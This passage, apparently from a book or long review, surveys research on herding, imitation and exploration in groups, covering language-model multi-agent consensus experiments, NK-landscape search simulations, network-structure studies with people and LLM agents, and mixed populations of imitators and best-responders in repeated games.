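In these experiments, each agent saw the whole group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, instead studied agents that met in random pairs and each chose one of two words. In this coordination game, both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings. Flint and colleagues recorded how four models responded to every possible memory, then used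 these records to simulate much larger groups.

The groups sometimes amplified a preference that individual agents already had. They also developed preferences when individual agents had none, and reversed existing ones. Agents based on Llama 3.1 individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between the words "White" and "African", but among groups that reached consensus, 60% of those with three agents chose "African", as did 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. Whichever word gets an early lead usually wins in a small group, but in a large one chance fluctuations average out, as they do among Kirman's ants, and a small but steady pull toward one word decides the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two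 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Large groups found it harder to agree in De Marzo and colleagues' first study, but settled more reliably on one particular word in Flint and colleagues' simulations. These results are compatible because agents in the first study read a list of opinions, while those in the simulations met one partner at a time. A narrow majority is harder to follow when the list is longer.

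### When quick agreement helps

Quick agreement is useful when a group needs a convention, such as a name for a file format or a side of the road to drive on. The benefit comes from everyone making the same choice, so if the options are otherwise equal, it does not matter which one led early. More exploration would only delay the benefit.

When agents agree on a factual question because they copied each other, their agreement adds no evidence, as in an information cascade. Fast copying then does harm because it ends the search before other agents have contributed what they know. Hashemi and colleagues cite an experiment by Han and colleagues in which seven agents judged misinformation. Agents in denser networks agreed faster but were more likely to become confident in a wrong answer.

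Many practical decisions have elements of both. ScienceAlert's report on the consensus experiments gives the example of agents that keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in a codebase. Consistency makes the code easier to work with, but each new use makes the function harder to replace.

Groups can do better on factual questions if agents share reasons as well as answers. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated 9,600 groups, most with 32 agents. Over eight rounds, the agents exchanged short messages, each containing an answer and one reason for it. On mathematics questions, majorities switched from a wrong answer to the correct one more often than from correct to wrong. Agents with the correct answer also had the most influence on others. On political statements, which had no correct answer, the discussions often moved opinions toward the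 political right.

### Reducing herding

Some changes to the song charts reduced herding without changing the model. Randomising the order of the titles lowered divergence in 12 of the 13 models. Under strong influence, letting agents read 12 songs instead of four lowered divergence in every model, and the mean fell from 1.19 to 0.75. The charts still varied almost as much from world to world. Turning one chart into another would require moving about 48% of the recommendations, compared with 57% before. Making the models' outputs less random did not help.

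Making a model better at resisting its peers' wrong answers can also make it less likely to accept their right ones. Hashemi and colleagues cite tests of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which most methods that improved resistance had this effect. Reasoning helped models both resist wrong answers and accept right ones on questions they could work out for themselves, but the trade-off remained on two other tests, including one of factual recall.

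Another approach is to change whose answers each agent reads. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which every agent starts with its own noisy estimate of a number. Each agent then repeatedly averages the estimates it reads, while giving some weight to its original one. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted independent estimates that would be as accurate as the group's final answer. It equals 1/Σq_i², where q_i is the weight of agent i's original estimate in that answer.

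If every agent pays attention almost exclusively to the most prominent source, the effective sample size is at most eight, however large the group. If agents instead give equal weight to everyone they are linked to, and the links run both ways, the effective sample size approaches (Σd_i)²/Σd_i² in the long run, where d_i is the number of links agent i has. This formula gives about four for 100 agents linked only to one central agent, and 100 for 100 agents with either ten or 50 links each. Spreading attention evenly therefore matters more than having each agent read many peers.

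Liu and colleagues therefore give each source a "price" that rises when the source receives more than its share of attention. The higher the price, the less weight other agents give that source. A chart ranked by popularity does the opposite. In theory, the price eventually equalises influence and removes herding. In experiments with language-model agents on adapted versions of three benchmarks, narrow attention likewise caused herding and the price countered it. But equal influence is best only if all agents are equally well informed, because it also limits an expert's influence.

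Consulting many agents also helps only if they provide independent information. Liu and colleagues' agents formed their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. The agents in the song experiment saw totals that covered all their predecessors, but most of those predecessors had seen earlier totals before choosing.

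## Teams searching for the best solution

The agents in the song experiments chose from a fixed list. A team that designs a drug or writes software has to build its own candidates, usually by changing existing ones, and it succeeds as soon as one member finds the best solution. Members can also test how good each candidate is. Copying can still mislead them, because the best candidate so far may not lead to anything better, while a worse one may be only a few changes away from the best solution.

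### A problem with more than one peak

Suppose a solution is a string of three bits. A string scores 6 points if it has no 1s, 4 if it has one, 7 if it has two and 10 if it has three. The best solution is 111, but 000 is a local peak, meaning that changing any one bit lowers the score. An agent that starts with a random string, changes one random bit at a time and keeps only improvements will get stuck at 000 a quarter of the time.

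Researchers generate larger problems of this kind with the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman devised in the late 1980s to study evolution. N is the number of bits, and K determines how much they interact. Each bit i contributes a random number f_i between 0 and 1, which depends on its own value and the values of the next K bits, counting in a circle. The score of a string x is the average contribution:

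score(x) = (1/N) Σ_i f_i(x_i, x_(i+1), …, x_(i+K))

A complete set of scores is called a landscape. If K = 0, an agent can improve each bit separately, and the landscape has a single peak. If K is larger, changing one bit alters K + 1 contributions, so a change that improves one string may make another worse. In *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning* (2015), the physicist José Fontanari studied three landscapes, each containing the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits. The landscape with K = 0 had one peak, the one with K = 2 had five, and the one with K = 4 had 53.

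### Copying a piece of the best solution

Fontanari first tested copying on a number puzzle in *Imitative learning as a connector of collective brains* (2014). Each of ten letters stands for a different digit, and the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT has to be correct. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign the digits, and only one works. The error of an assignment is the difference between ROBERT and the sum of the other two numbers. In *Agent-based models of collective intelligence* (2018), Reia, Amado and Fontanari counted 101 local peaks, wrong assignments that any swap of two digits makes worse.

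On each turn, an agent does one of two things:

- **Copy, with probability p.** The agent finds the assignment with the smallest error among the agents it can see. It picks a random letter on which its own assignment differs and adopts the better agent's digit for that letter. The letter that had this digit takes the old one in exchange.
- **Explore, with probability 1 − p.** The agent swaps the digits of two random letters.

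The bit-string version works the same way, except that the agent copies one differing bit or flips a random bit. Each agent therefore imitates on some turns and explores on others. The copying is payoff-based, but the agent copies only one piece of the solution at a time, and that piece may not work without the rest. In one of Fontanari's examples, copying a digit from a better assignment raises the error from 1,447,603 to 1,448,608.

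The search ends when any agent finds the solution. Fontanari counted the total number of turns taken by all the agents together. Without copying, a group needs about 4.1 million turns on average, whatever its size. Seven agents that can all see one another and copy with probability p = 0.6 need about 150,000, roughly a thirtieth as many. Each agent then takes about 21,000 turns instead of 590,000.

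However, this comparison overstates the benefit of copying. The independent agents accept every random change, even if it increases the error, so they do no better than guessing. Agents use the errors only when they copy. An independent agent that kept only the changes that reduced its error would be a stronger baseline, at least on problems with few local peaks.

The best amount of copying also depends on what agents do when they have nothing to copy. In the first version, an agent that tried to copy an assignment identical to its own wasted its turn. In a later version, it made a random change instead. Reia and colleagues found that the best setting was then five agents with p of about 0.96, which again gave a saving of just over thirtyfold. Agents in such a group stay close to the best solution so far, and whichever agent holds it does most of the exploring.

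### Why large groups get stuck

With p = 0.5, a group of 20 agents solved the puzzle in about a twentieth of the turns that independent agents needed. With p = 0.6, the same group needed seven times as many turns as independent agents on average, though many searches finished quickly and a minority took extremely long. Fontanari's fit to the slowest searches implies that about one in six took more than 13 times as many turns as independent agents.

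This happens because several agents come to hold copies of the same mediocre solution. Suppose a group working on the three-bit problem has gathered at 000, and one agent flips a bit to get 001. Its score falls from 6 to 4, and it still sees other agents at 000. If p = 0.8, it has an 80% chance of copying them on its next turn and returning to 000. Otherwise it flips a random bit, which produces a string with two 1s in two cases out of three. Its chance of reaching such a string on this turn is therefore about 13%, compared with 67% if it were alone. If it does reach one, it scores 7 and the others start copying it.

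In a small group, all the agents may leave 000 at about the same time, so nobody is left there to copy. This hardly ever happens in a large group. Fontanari's measurements on the puzzle fit this explanation. With p = 0.6, the smallest error in a group of six typically changed every three to five rounds, while in a group of 17 it could stay the same for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Groups searching the bit strings got stuck in the same way. On the landscape with five peaks, the second-highest peak scored 98% as much as the highest and differed from it in three bits. A group of ten agents that almost always copied would typically stay at this second peak for nearly the whole search, with its members' strings differing by less than one bit on average, and then jump to the solution. On the landscape with 53 peaks, Fontanari could not get groups of more than 12 agents to find the best string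 when p was 0.8.

On the landscape with a single peak, copying was never worse than searching independently. Five agents that always copied needed about a fiftieth as many turns as independent searchers, because there was no wrong peak where the group could get stuck.

Large groups can avoid the trap by copying less. With p = 0.3, the best group size for the puzzle was about 270 agents. Limiting whom each agent can see also helps. Twenty agents that all saw one another did better than independent agents only if p was below about 0.57. If each agent saw just one other, that threshold rose to about 0.87.

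Changing the agents' neighbours during the search can also help. In *Mobility helps problem-solving systems to avoid Groupthink* (Gomes, Reia and colleagues, 2018), agents wandered around a square and copied only those nearby. On a landscape with 50 peaks, movement could keep the group from getting trapped, and the group then did better than independent agents at every size. On a landscape with one peak, movement slowed the group slightly because it broke up clusters of agents that were already searching in the right direction.

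### Groups whose members copy at different rates

So far every agent in a group has had the same p. In *When more of the same is better*, Fontanari (2016) tested whether a mixture works better. He compared three kinds of group, all with an average p of 0.5. In uniform groups, every agent had p = 0.5. In the second, each agent's p was a random number between 0 and 1. In the third, each agent had a p of 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, so about a third of the members were pure explorers and another third copied whenever they could.

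On landscapes with a single peak, the best strategy was for everyone to copy all the time. Of the three kinds of group, the one with p values of 0, 0.5 and 1 did best because it had the most constant copiers. Groups split equally between constant copiers and pure explorers did even better.

On landscapes with several peaks, whether mixed groups outperformed uniform ones depended on group size. With 12-bit strings and K = 3, uniform groups of between about 20 and 2,000 agents easily got trapped on lower peaks. Mixed groups mostly avoided this and did slightly better than independent agents. At some sizes, they needed less than a tenth as many turns as uniform groups. But copying worked best in smaller groups, with roughly as many agents as bits, where uniform groups were faster than mixed ones.

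In Fontanari's mixed groups, frequent copiers had their best chance of finding the solution when the group had seven members, the most efficient size. In larger groups, where copying tends to trap the search, the agents who copied least were the most likely to find it. Explorers therefore slow a group of the right size slightly but can prevent a very long delay in one that is too large.

On longer, 18-bit strings, mixed groups did slightly better than uniform groups with fewer than ten agents, but uniform groups did much better with ten to 30. A manager who could choose the group's size would still pick a uniform group, but one who had to work with a large team would do better with a mixed one.

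Because the average p was always 0.5, these results do not show whether a mixed group could beat a uniform one with the best p for its size. In Fontanari's earlier tests on the landscape with 53 peaks, a uniform group of any size could at least match independent agents if p was low enough. The members here also shared one goal, so nobody gained by leaving the exploration to others, whereas copiers in the social learning tournament could displace the explorers they depended on.

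An explorer's position in the group also matters. Reia and Fontanari (2016), in *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes*, simulated 125 agents searching a landscape with 296 peaks. In one network, a central agent was linked to 84 others. The group did best when this agent copied slightly more than the others. It did very badly when the central agent always copied, and also suffered when that agent only explored, even though the others could still learn from it. One likely reason is that many agents could learn of one another's progress only through the central agent, which had to copy that progress to pass it on.

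### Fast and slow networks

Limiting whom agents can see protects a group from bad solutions but also delays the spread of good ones. Lazer and Friedman (2007) predicted from their simulations that on problems with many peaks, the delay would be worthwhile in the long run because members of slower groups would explore different possibilities for longer.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested the prediction with people and found the opposite. They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional map for the spot with the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds, everyone picked a spot, then saw its payoff and the choices and payoffs of their three neighbours in the network. Across the eight networks tested, the average distance between two people ranged from 2.2 links in the fastest to 3.9 in the slowest. Groups in faster networks earned more,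 even on difficult maps.

A later reanalysis of 232 of these games supports the finding, but the games used only eight networks. Players earned about 4.7 fewer points per choice for each additional link in the average distance between them. This association is statistically significant if each game counts as a separate observation (p = 0.010) but not if each network does (p = 0.082).

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed that both results could be right. They simulated groups of 100 agents searching for the best 15-bit string. In each round, an agent went through these steps:

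1. It looked at the solutions of a few of its contacts, usually three.
2. It picked either the one with the highest score (payoff-based copying) or the most common one (majority copying), depending on the simulation.
3. If this solution was better than its own, the agent adopted it.
4. If not, the agent tried changing one bit of its own solution and kept the change if it helped.

When agents used payoff-based copying on landscapes with many peaks, slower networks reached better solutions, as Lazer and Friedman had predicted, but faster networks did better when agents used majority copying, as Mason and Watts had found. Payoff-based copying spreads each improvement so quickly that agents in a fast network soon all reach the same local peak, where no single change helps. Majority copying spreads new solutions more slowly, so a fast network can speed their spread without ending the search.

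Payoff-based copying did best early on, but after 200 rounds majority copying with samples of three was ahead in all ten networks that Barkoczi and Galesic tested. On landscapes with a single peak, groups found the best solution under every rule, and found it fastest with payoff-based copying.

This form of majority copying is much safer than the one that distorted the song charts, because agents adopt a popular solution only if it is better than their own. Otherwise they explore, as critical social learners do.

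Groups also did better when each agent looked at fewer contacts. Suppose a group is divided between two solutions and only a fifth of the agents hold the better one. The better solution has a majority in about 10% of random samples of three contacts, but in only 2% of samples of nine. Small samples therefore give a rare but good solution more chances to spread. They also make agents less likely to find something worth copying early on, so agents explore more.

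Groups that only copied or only explored fell short of this. Agents that copied random contacts with better solutions, but never explored, did well at first and then ran out of new solutions to copy. Agents that only explored eventually overtook them but had no way to share what they found.

It is less certain that this explains people's behaviour. Barkoczi and Galesic point out that Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared, which resembles majority copying. But nobody knows exactly which rules the participants followed. Mason and Watts suggested that people copied only partially and imprecisely, which kept enough variety in the group for fast communication to be useful.

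*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on difficult statistical problems and adopted a solution only if it was better. Groups with slower networks consistently found better solutions, as the simulations predict for payoff-based copying.

Teammates can also combine their ideas instead of copying finished solutions. In the simulations for *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), two agents could collaborate to reach solutions that neither would have found alone. Fast networks did better than slow ones when agents mainly collaborated, but worse when they mainly copied. Groups also did well when they collaborated first and copied later. If they spent at least one of ten rounds collaborating before they began to copy, a network that linked everybody did better than a simple chain, both for the best member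 and on average.

The effect of skill differences also depends on the network. In the model from *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan, 2024), groups with diverse skills did better than uniform ones on complex tasks if the network was dense, but worse if it was sparse. On simple tasks, diversity always reduced performance.

### Taking breaks from one another

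A group can also keep its members' solutions varied by letting them communicate only some of the time. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested this with groups of three people. Each person had 17 rounds to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. In some groups, members saw one another's routes after every round, in others only every third round, and in others never.

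In a second set of trials, participants could reload their own best earlier route with one click. The table shows how often at least one member of a group found the shortest route.

| When members saw one another's routes | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found it when members could reload their own best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
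| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Constant contact reduced the chance of finding the shortest route. Groups with intermittent contact found it about as often as groups with none (48.3% and 44.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Intermittent contact still let members with poor routes learn from better ones, and the average quality of all the routes was higher than with no contact and as good as with constant contact.

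The most surprising improvement was among the leaders, who had no better route to copy. Their routes improved most in the rounds when they saw their partners' work after a break. A worse route may contain correct links that the best one lacks, and partners who have been working separately are more likely to have found such links. Fontanari's agents cannot benefit this way, because they copy only from the best solution they can see.

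When people could reload an old route, taking breaks no longer gave an advantage. Their routes were better on average, but they tried 20–29% fewer different ones. Returning to one's own best solution has much the same effect as copying someone else's, because both bring the search back to solutions the group already knows.

### Language models on the same task

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) gave the Mason–Watts task to groups of 16 language-model agents, using the same eight networks and 15 rounds as the original. The agents searched a grid of 101 by 101 cells with payoffs from 0 to 100, and each agent could see the full history of choices and payoffs for itself and its three neighbours. The original maps are not public, so He and colleagues made 60 new ones at three levels of difficulty. Every agent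 ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

With the default instructions, 7,677 of the agents' 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the grid. Each agent chose without seeing the others' choices, but they were all copies of the same model with the same instructions, so a group's 16 first choices almost always gave it information about only one position.

He and colleagues then used one added sentence to ask each agent to make its first choice at random. This raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.44 points, whereas the choice of network made a difference of less than 3 points for any type of artificial agent. Agents with random starts were still 6.53 points ahead in the final round.

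On the hardest maps, only about 5% of cells are worth 80 points or more. By a rough calculation, sixteen random choices have a 56% chance of including at least one such cell, compared with about 5% for a single choice, which is why the start matters so much.

To see how well the task could be done, He and colleagues also tested two Bayesian agents, programs that use the same observations to estimate the payoff of every cell. For each cell x, such a program calculates an expected payoff μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is larger where it has little information nearby. The first program chooses the cell with the highest value of

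μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ determines how strongly uncertainty attracts it. The second chooses the cell with the highest expected improvement over f*, the best payoff it has seen so far:

(μ(x) − f*)Φ(z) + σ(x)φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − f*)/σ(x)

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Both programs start with random choices, so the fairest comparison is with the language-model agents that also started randomly.

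In the table, a choice counts as copying if it is within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. The correlation shows whether agents who copied more also earned more. The ranges for payoffs and for finding the peak cover the three difficulty levels, and the ranges for the Bayesian programs also cover both programs. People's payoffs are not comparable because they searched different maps.

| Agents | Choices that count as copying | Correlation of copying with payoff | Average payoff in the final round | Games in which an agent found a payoff of at least 99 |
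|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 0.69 | – | – |
| Language model, default | 77% | 0.25 | 84–91 | 25–54% |
| Language model, random start | 86% | 0.42 | 93–97 | 62–76% |
| Bayesian programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 97–100 | 91–99% |
| Random choices | Under 1% | – | 39–47 | 11% |

Frequent copying did not by itself cause poor performance. The agents with random starts copied more than the default agents and did much better, and the Bayesian programs copied nearly as much as the default agents and did best of all. He and colleagues conclude from the low correlation that the language-model agents often moved to their neighbours' positions regardless of how well those neighbours were doing.

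The way copying was measured weakens this conclusion, however. A default agent that stayed near the centre in the second round counted as a copier, even though it had chosen the centre on its own. Once a whole group had gathered in one place, every agent that stayed there also counted as copying. By the final round, the artificial agents were two or three cells apart on average, compared with ten for people. The correlation also cannot show that copying raised anyone's payoff, because an agent near a good cell will earn more and will probably have neighbours there too.

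Faster networks helped the Bayesian programs and the language-model agents with random starts, as they had helped people. For the language-model agents with random starts, each additional link in the average distance between agents lowered the average payoff by 1.37 points. For the default agents, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, probably because they spent the first few rounds moving away from the same spot and had little information to share.

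Faster networks had lost their advantage by the final round for all the artificial agents. They therefore helped these groups reach good cells sooner but did not lead them to better ones. Slow networks showed no sign of being better on harder maps, although 15 rounds leave little time for a long-run advantage to appear.

He and colleagues tested only one model with one set of instructions, on a task that suits the Bayesian programs particularly well because nearby cells have similar payoffs. The model is also well behind the best systems of late 2026, and a newer one might not start at the centre. But any group of identical agents can make the same first choice if nothing makes them differ, so this is worth checking for before adding more agents.

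### Choosing which teammate to rely on

An agent that can see only some of its teammates' work also has to find out whose work is good. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* with agents that repeatedly passed arithmetic questions to one of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agents did not know these rates, but they could see how each peer had performed so far.

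GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model all tended to settle on one peer within the first few of 50 rounds. In many runs, they chose the worse peer and never switched. A standard program that, like one of the Bayesian programs, gives a bonus to less-tested options mostly chose the better peer.

The peers are so similar that even thorough testing would often fail to show which is better. After 25 questions each, the better peer would be ahead only about 72% of the time. The fact that the models stopped testing so early is therefore stronger evidence of poor exploration than the fact that they sometimes picked the worse peer.

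Choi and colleagues also gave groups of agents harder tasks, in which each agent chose a peer to consult and then revised its answer. Telling the agents to balance exploring and exploiting often worked worse than choosing peers at random. Performance improved substantially when a separate algorithm chose the peers and favoured ones the agent had not yet tested in similar situations. The sentence that helped so much on the Mason–Watts task specified one action, a random first choice. An agent told to balance exploration and exploitation must work out for itself when to explore, which is the judgment these models lacked.

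## Imitators among experimenters and best-responders in repeated games

In team search, a solution scores the same no matter how many members have it, but in many repeated games an action's payoff depends on how many others take it. Copying a successful action can therefore make it less successful. For example, a fishing site that gives two crews good catches may give poor ones if four crews fish there.

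### Imitators who follow the average

*Experimentation, imitation, and stochastic stability* (Gale and Rosenthal, 1999) models a group of experimenters and imitators who play the same game repeatedly. The experimenters are explorers because they try out actions for themselves. The imitators observe the whole group and conform to its average action. Cartwright (2003) points out in *Learning to play approximate Nash equilibria in games with many players* that they do this regardless of the action's payoff.

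A 1996 working paper version describes the actions as strategic substitutes, meaning that the more the others do, the less an agent gains by doing more. Firms that sell the same product are in this position, because each firm's output lowers the price for all of them.

The game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone takes the same action and nobody would gain by being the only one to change. Gale and Rosenthal proved that the group gets close to this equilibrium with probability 1, wherever it starts. The group then either converges to the equilibrium or stays near it without settling, depending on the model's parameters. In an addendum, Gale and Rosenthal (2001) found a sharp boundary between the parameters that lead to each outcome.

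A simpler market, not taken from their papers, shows how such details can matter. Ten firms make the same product, and each earns 110 minus the total output on every unit it sells. In equilibrium, each firm makes 10 units. Suppose they all start at 11, and in each round every firm switches to the output that would earn it the most if the others kept theirs unchanged. They all cut to 5.5, then jump to 30.25, then stop producing.

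Now suppose only one firm reacts this way, while the other nine move to the group's average. The one firm cuts to 5.5, which brings the average to 10.45, and the average's distance from 10 keeps shrinking by 55% a round. The imitators steady the group because the firms no longer all correct the same error at once. But if the imitators copy the one firm's new output instead of the average, the wild swings return.

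Sobel (2000) notes in *Economists' Models of Learning* that Gale and Rosenthal's rules suit changing environments, although they analysed only a stationary one. Their results therefore don't show how well a group using these rules would follow a moving equilibrium.

### Five fishing crews

Other models replace the experimenters with best-responders. A best-responder picks the action with the highest payoff against the others' current actions, so it has to know both how actions determine payoffs and what the others are doing. The imitators in these models usually copy the agent with the highest payoff.

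Suppose five fishing crews choose between two sites, A and B. Crowding lowers the payoff at each site, so this is an anti-coordination game.

| Crews at A | Each crew at A earns | Each crew at B earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |

Crews R1, R2 and R3 are best-responders, and I1 and I2 are imitators. Each crew can see what the others earn, and one crew reconsiders at a time. R1 and R2 start at A.

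| Revision | Crew | Reasoning | Crews at A afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R3, at B | It earns 5, and would earn 4 as the third crew at A, so it stays | R1, R2 |
| 2 | I1, at B | The highest earners are at A, so it moves there | R1, R2, I1 |
| 3 | I1, at A | The highest earners are now at B, so it moves back | R1, R2 |
| 4 | I2, at B | The highest earners are at A, so it moves there | R1, R2, I2 |
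| 5 | R1, at A | It earns 4, and would earn 5 as the third crew at B, so it moves | R2, I2 |
| 6 | I1, at B | The highest earners are at A, so it moves there | R2, I2, I1 |
| 7 | R2, at A | It earns 4, and would earn 5 at B, so it moves | I1, I2 |

The group has now reached an equilibrium, a state in which no agent would change its action under its own rule. The imitators are already at the site with the highest earners, and a best-responder that joined them would earn 4 instead of 5.

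I1 moved to A in the second revision because crews there were earning 6, but its arrival lowered earnings there to 4. Unlike a best-responder, an imitator doesn't account for the effect of its own move. Even so, the imitators end up earning 6 and the best-responders 5, because the best-responders left A when it became crowded.

With three imitators and two best-responders, the group never settles. Both best-responders eventually move to B and stay there. Whenever only two of the imitators are at A, the third sees them earning more and joins them. All three then earn 4, and one of them leaves for B. The group keeps moving among four states, one with all three imitators at A and three with only two of them there. A set of states that the group keeps moving among in this way is called a fluctuation set.

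The constant movement makes little difference to earnings here. If the next to reconsider is chosen at random, crews average 5.35 points a day, compared with 5.40 in the equilibrium.

### Which mixtures settle

Pouria Ramazi and co-authors have studied when such groups settle, allowing different agents to have different payoffs. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) analyses imitators alone. *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) covers mixtures of imitators and best-responders in coordination games, where agents do better by matching others. *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022) covers anti-coordination games and groups in which some agents play each kind of game.

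| Population | Whom imitators copy | Who revises | Does it settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitators alone | The highest earner in the population | Any one agent at a time | Proved to reach an equilibrium or a fluctuation set |
| Imitators and best-responders in coordination games | A neighbour who earns more | One agent at a time | Proved for some orders of revision, open for others as of 2023 |
| Imitators and best-responders in anti-coordination games | The highest earner in the population | One agent at a time | Proved to settle if and only if an equilibrium exists |
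| Imitators and both kinds of best-responder | The highest earner in the population | One agent at a time | May fluctuate forever, even if an equilibrium exists |

Fu and Ramazi also proved that imitators always settle if they all play coordination games. The same is true if they all play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. A population of imitators therefore keeps fluctuating only if some members play anti-coordination games, as the fishing crews do.

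In coordination games, mixed groups can always reach an equilibrium through at least one order of revisions. If agents are picked at random to revise, the group will eventually settle, because a suitable order will come up. Whether it settles is still an open question when agents revise in a fixed pattern, such as a rota, which might never include a suitable order.

The fishing crews illustrate the result for anti-coordination games. The group reaches an equilibrium with two imitators and three best-responders, but no equilibrium exists with three imitators and two best-responders.

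### Why two rules that settle alone can cycle together

Conformists are best-responders that prefer common actions, and nonconformists are best-responders that prefer rare ones. A group of only conformists or only nonconformists settles. According to *Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics*, the proofs use a potential function, a number that moves in one direction with every switch. The number cannot rise or fall forever in a finite group, so the switching must stop.

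In a simple case with two options, each conformist chooses the option that most of the others have chosen, and each nonconformist chooses the other one. Every switch by a conformist raises the number of pairs of agents that have made the same choice, and every switch by a nonconformist lowers it. In a mixed group, one type can therefore undo the other's changes to this number.

A conformist and a nonconformist are enough to produce a cycle. If both are on A, the nonconformist moves to B and the conformist follows. The nonconformist then returns to A and the conformist follows again, so both are back on A.

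An imitator that copies the highest earner behaves like a conformist when the highest earners play the common action and like a nonconformist when they play the rare one. A potential function that works for the best-responders in a group may therefore fail once imitators join.

Cycling can also start when a single agent uses two rules. In one of Cartwright's examples, two players choose among three actions, and each sometimes copies the higher earner and sometimes switches to an action that would earn it more. When both play A, player 1 earns 3 and player 2 earns 1. Player 2 can raise its payoff to 2 by switching to B. But player 1 still earns 3 with A, so the next time player 2 imitates, it goes back to A and earns 1 again. This cycle can repeat forever, although each player would earn 10 if both played C. If the players used only one of the rules, they would eventually stop switching.

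Mixing rules can also end a cycle. In another of Cartwright's examples, with four actions, players who only look for improvements of their own can cycle through four states in which one player earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Player 1 can break the cycle partway through by copying player 2's action, C. Both players earn nothing at first, but player 2 can then gain by switching to B, which gives each of them 10. From there, further improvements lead them both to D, where each earns 100. Copying helped because it moved player 1 to an action that it had no immediate reason to choose.

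A group of conformists and nonconformists may never settle, but the choice of learning rule can matter even in groups that always do. *Why Learning Doesnt Add Up* compares the equilibria that different learning rules select. It concentrates on games in which almost every starting point leads to the same equilibrium, so the result does not depend on random shocks pushing the group from one equilibrium to another.

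### Why the swings shrink in large populations

In the fishing example, a fluctuation moves one crew out of five, or 20% of the group. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026) asked in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* what happens to such fluctuations as the population grows. Imitators in their model copy the highest earner in the whole population, and best-responders react to the share of people who have chosen each option. At each step, one person picked at random revises their choice.

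Suppose the choice is between enrolling for a flu shot and not enrolling, and people can change their minds. If x is the share enrolled, a conformist enrols when x is at or above a personal threshold, and a nonconformist enrols when x is at or below one. The thresholds come from the payoffs. Let a and b be what a person earns by enrolling when everyone else enrols and when nobody else does, and let c and d be the corresponding payoffs for not enrolling. The threshold is then:

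τ = (d − b)/(a + d − b − c)

The person is a conformist if the denominator is positive and a nonconformist if it is negative.

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi proved that as the population grows, the swings in x shrink to zero with probability 1. The population may never stop fluctuating, but it spends nearly all its time close to an equilibrium.

To see why, let g(x) be the share of people whose rule currently tells them to enrol. If each person revises once per unit of time on average, x changes at this average rate:

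dx/dt = g(x) − x

In a large population, each revision moves x by only 1/N and chance variations largely cancel out, so x closely follows this average path. Apart from some special starting points, the direction of movement depends only on x. If x is rising as it passes 25%, it will rise every time it is at 25%. To cycle, it would have to come back down through 25%, which it cannot do, so it must settle.

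This is consistent with the loop between the conformist and the nonconformist. In a group of two, each switch changes the share of agents choosing A by one half, so the share can jump past the point where a larger group would settle.

In one of Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's examples, 69% of the population are imitators, 19% are nonconformists of three types, and 12% are conformists. Enrolment starts at zero and approaches 28.6%. At this level, the conformists and two types of nonconformist, who make up 28% of the population, all enrol. The remaining 0.6% come from the imitators and the third type of nonconformist. Almost all the imitators stay unenrolled, because once enrolment exceeds 28.6%, the highest earners are people who have not enrolled.

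The conformists' threshold is about 28.1%, close to the 28.6% at which most imitators change direction. In a town of 100, no whole number of people falls between these two levels. The conformists want to leave when 28 people are enrolled, and the imitators want to leave when 29 are. In a town of 400, the two levels are about 112 and 114 people, so enrolment can move between 114 and 115 without any conformist wanting to leave. In simulations, the swings also shrank as the town grew from 100 to 200 to 400 people.

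Aghaeeyan and Ramazi conclude that large swings in real enrolment would more likely come from outside causes, such as outbreaks, policy changes or supply problems, than from social learning alone. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions that everyone responds to the whole population rather than to a few neighbours, that payoffs change linearly with enrolment, and that people revise one at a time. If many revise at once, enrolment can overshoot the equilibrium however large the town is, as happens in the Minority Game, where agents compete to be on the less crowded side.

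The proof also rules out some exact ties in payoffs. If the best-paid people on each side earned the same over a range of enrolment levels, imitators would have no reason to prefer either side and could switch back and forth indefinitely.

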